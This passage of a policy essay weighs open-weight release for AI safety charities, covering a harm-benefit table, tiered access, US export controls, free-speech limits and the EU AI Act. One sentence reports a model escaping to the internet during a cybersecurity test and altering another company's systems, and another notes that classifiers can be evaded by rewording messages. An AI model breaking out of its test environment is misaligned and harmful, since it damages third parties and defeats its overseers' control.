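The values below are also invented, and H is still 5,000 points. They are meant to show why one openness policy is unlikely to suit everything a charity makes.

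| Release | B | p | m | Extra expected harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research model | 5 | 0.01% | 20% | 0.1 | Publish |
| Safety classifier | 8 | 0.05% | 10% | 0.25 | Publish |
| Model level with existing open ones | 10 | 2% | 5% | 5 | Publish, if the benefit is real |
| Model ahead of existing open ones | 20 | 2% | 50% | 50 | Offer gated access first |

#### A small research model

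A safety charity should normally publish a small language model along with its training data, because such a model usually has little power to cause a disaster and publication lets researchers run experiments that gated access seldom allows. EleutherAI's models trained on data with the biological threat documents filtered out are a good example.

But a model's subject can matter more than its size. Seger and colleagues warn that people can easily modify specialised scientific tools to design new toxins. A small model trained on the structures of viruses would need a much higher p than the one in the table. So would a small image generator, if the charity counted the sexual images of children that offenders would make with it.

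#### A safety classifier

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight models that check text against rules. A website gives the model a user's post and the site's own policy, such as a ban on selling fake passports. The model decides whether the post breaks the policy and writes out its reasoning so that staff can check the decision. TechInformed reports that OpenAI released both models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and that the smaller one runs on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

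Unlike a hosted service, published weights let a website check private messages without sending them to another company. Publishing them also adds little general ability, because OpenAI made the classifiers from gpt-oss, which was already public.

The main risk is that a fraudster can download the classifier and rewrite a message until it passes. A website can reduce that risk by using its own policy and other filters. OpenAI acknowledged that conventional classifiers trained on many labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, and that the released models may be too slow or expensive to check everything. Even so, this kind of release probably fits a safety mission best, because the charity is giving away a safeguard.

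#### A model level with existing open ones

Directors are most likely to deceive themselves here by setting m low and leaving B at 10. A benefit that large is plausible only if the model offers something the others lack, such as versions saved throughout its training. Otherwise, the charity might do more for safety by studying somebody else's model and spending the training budget on research.

#### A model ahead of the rest

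The table doubles B for this model because people also gain more from a better model, but the extra harm is still two and a half times the benefit. B would have to exceed 50 points to justify publishing, so a charity would need evidence of an unusually large gain, or good reason to think that p is much lower than 2 per cent.

Gated access is the better starting point because it would let researchers and defenders use the model first. The charity could reconsider once other open models catch up, which has usually taken months. Publishing then would lose some of the benefit of being first but avoid most of the responsibility for the harm.

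### How the wording of the mission changes the choice

Directors must pursue the purpose in their charity's founding documents, so two boards with identical models and evidence may have to choose differently.

Suppose a release would bring 10 points of benefit, 7 from general usefulness, such as cheaper translation, and 3 from better safety research, but would also add 5 points of expected harm. A charity founded to spread the benefits of AI can count all 10 points and publish, but one founded only to reduce the dangers of AI should probably count just the 3 points from safety research, which don't outweigh the harm.

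| Purpose in the founding documents | What the directors may probably do | What they would struggle to justify |
|---|---|---|
| To publish AI technology openly | Delay a release, filter the training data, or decline to train a dangerous model | Keeping every model closed for good |
| To make AI benefit everyone | Publish weights, run a free service, or give away what the model produces | A choice that mainly enriches insiders |
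| To make AI safe | Publish or withhold, whichever reduces danger | Publishing a leading model without assessing the risk |

A charitable purpose of openness gives directors the least discretion. If they come to believe that publication is dangerous, they may have to amend the purpose, and earlier gifts may remain restricted to the old one. OpenAI's drafters avoided much of this difficulty in 2015 by adding "when applicable" to the promise to open source its technology.

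A mission of broad benefit gives the board the most discretion, since almost any sensible way of sharing AI can satisfy it. Supporters who gave money because they expected open weights would have little basis for objecting if the board chose a hosted service instead.

A charity whose mission is safety can withhold a model without much difficulty, but its directors have to treat release as a means to that mission. They should be able to explain how publishing a particular model reduces danger, and saying that people will find it useful doesn't explain that. Directors who withhold a model would still have to satisfy the IRS that the public benefits from the research, most easily by publishing their findings.

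A charity that wants both safety and openness should decide in advance which comes first when they conflict. Its founding documents might require the board to publish weights unless it finds in writing that release would create a serious danger, and to review each refusal every year. That would leave the judgement with the directors but make it harder for them to forget openness once a model starts to earn money.

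### Proposals for releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. A weak model could go straight to the public. A more capable one would have to meet stricter conditions, and the most dangerous weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases are.

A developer could demonstrate safety by writing what the UK AI Security Institute calls a safety case, a structured argument that makes precise claims about a model and supports each one with evidence. For example, a charity might claim that a novice could not use its model to make a known virus. To support that claim, it would need to test a version with the safeguards removed. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to develop the tests and set the thresholds, because formal international standards take too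 long to agree on.

Seger and colleagues describe some practical steps between closed and open:

1. The developer offers small versions of the model through a hosted service, followed by larger ones, and watches for misuse at each stage.
2. It lets chosen researchers download the weights after checking who they are, who funds them and what they plan to do.
3. It marks each copy with a unique fingerprint, where this is technically possible, so that it can trace a leak.
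4. It publishes the weights if the earlier stages reveal no serious problem.

If the developer has to keep adding filters and other safeguards during the first stage to stop misuse, it should expect the same misuse of an open model, because users can remove those safeguards. One leak at the second stage has the same effect as publication, so a charity should send out files only when hosted access isn't enough.

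Seger and colleagues also admit that staged release delays the benefits and may let less careful competitors win customers. They suggest that an independent body could decide which researchers get access, so that a developer can't favour its friends.

The biggest weakness of these proposals is that nobody has agreed where the tiers should begin. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from May 2025. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to people making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better than Opus 4 on general tests. Those tests don't measure skill with weapons, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous, but the public had no common standard for comparing the two models.

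The same problem arose with gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed its release for extra safety tests, but within weeks of the release DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues add that one serious misuse could turn the public against all open models, so even committed supporters of openness have a reason to want common rules.

### Legal limits in the United States

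As of the end of 2026, no federal law appears to require developers to get a licence before publishing model weights. The government has mostly treated open models more leniently than closed ones.

One example is the White House's voluntary programme for reviewing advanced models, which followed an executive order of 2 June 2026 and focuses on leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). CBS News reported in September that the White House had still not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check the details (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

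In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls this exemption a mistake. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse it from the same testing, and he is right that publication does not reduce the need for tests.

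#### Why export controls reach published weights poorly

Export controls let the government require a licence before someone sends sensitive goods, software or knowledge abroad. They work best when there is an identifiable sender, a recipient and something that crosses a border. Once weights are on a public website, anyone can copy them from anyone who has them, so there may be no identifiable sender to license.

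The main export rules also exclude most published material. Under the federal regulation *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR), unclassified software or technology is excluded once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. A developer who publishes weights therefore usually removes them from the export controls that would otherwise apply.

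Oddly, the export rules probably don't apply if a charity posts its weights for everyone, but probably do if it sends them only to vetted researchers who promise not to share them, because those weights are not "published". Many such transfers may need no licence, but the charity has to check, particularly when a researcher is a foreign citizen.

The government has taken the same approach in its own attempts to control AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a control on the weights of some advanced closed models in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and left out open-weight models. The department is not currently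 enforcing even that control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, suggested in August 2025 that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models.

The order Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 was much more forceful, but it concerned hosted models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to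 treat access to a model as an export. The order worked because Anthropic still controlled all access to the models. A charity that offers gated access to foreign researchers could in principle receive a similar order.

Officials could try to stop a developer before it publishes, or add a new exception to the rule on published material. The rule already has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. An exception for very capable models would deter an American charity, but it would not recall files already public or bind developers abroad.

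Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy suggests acting against the websites that host weights and the cloud companies that run large models, since US law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He compares a ban to copyright law, which is useful even though people break it. Such controls could work fairly well for a model that needs a rack of expensive processors, but poorly for one that runs on a laptop or on a foreign company's servers. MacCarthy acknowledges the problem of foreign servers and proposes cooperating with China to address it.

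#### Freedom of speech

A federal ban on publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But they still think that restricting open release would be a prior restraint, meaning the government would block a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants much tighter limits on AI, so this is a significant concession.

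In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. A charity might therefore win a case against a ban, but it would be unwise to count on winning when planning a release.

### Legal limits in the European Union

The EU's AI Act does not ban open-weight models. As adopted in 2024, it excuses open-source developers from some of the documentation it requires for general-purpose models, unless their model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk. A charity could therefore publish a small research model in Europe with fairly light duties, but would face much heavier ones for a model near the frontier.

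A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, helps developers comply. It advises them to put the main technical safeguards in place before release, whether the model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages their developers to concentrate on these safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

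Özcan and colleagues worry that European regulators could examine closed models carefully while paying little attention to open models of similar ability. They want the EU's AI Office to develop tests specifically for open-weight models.
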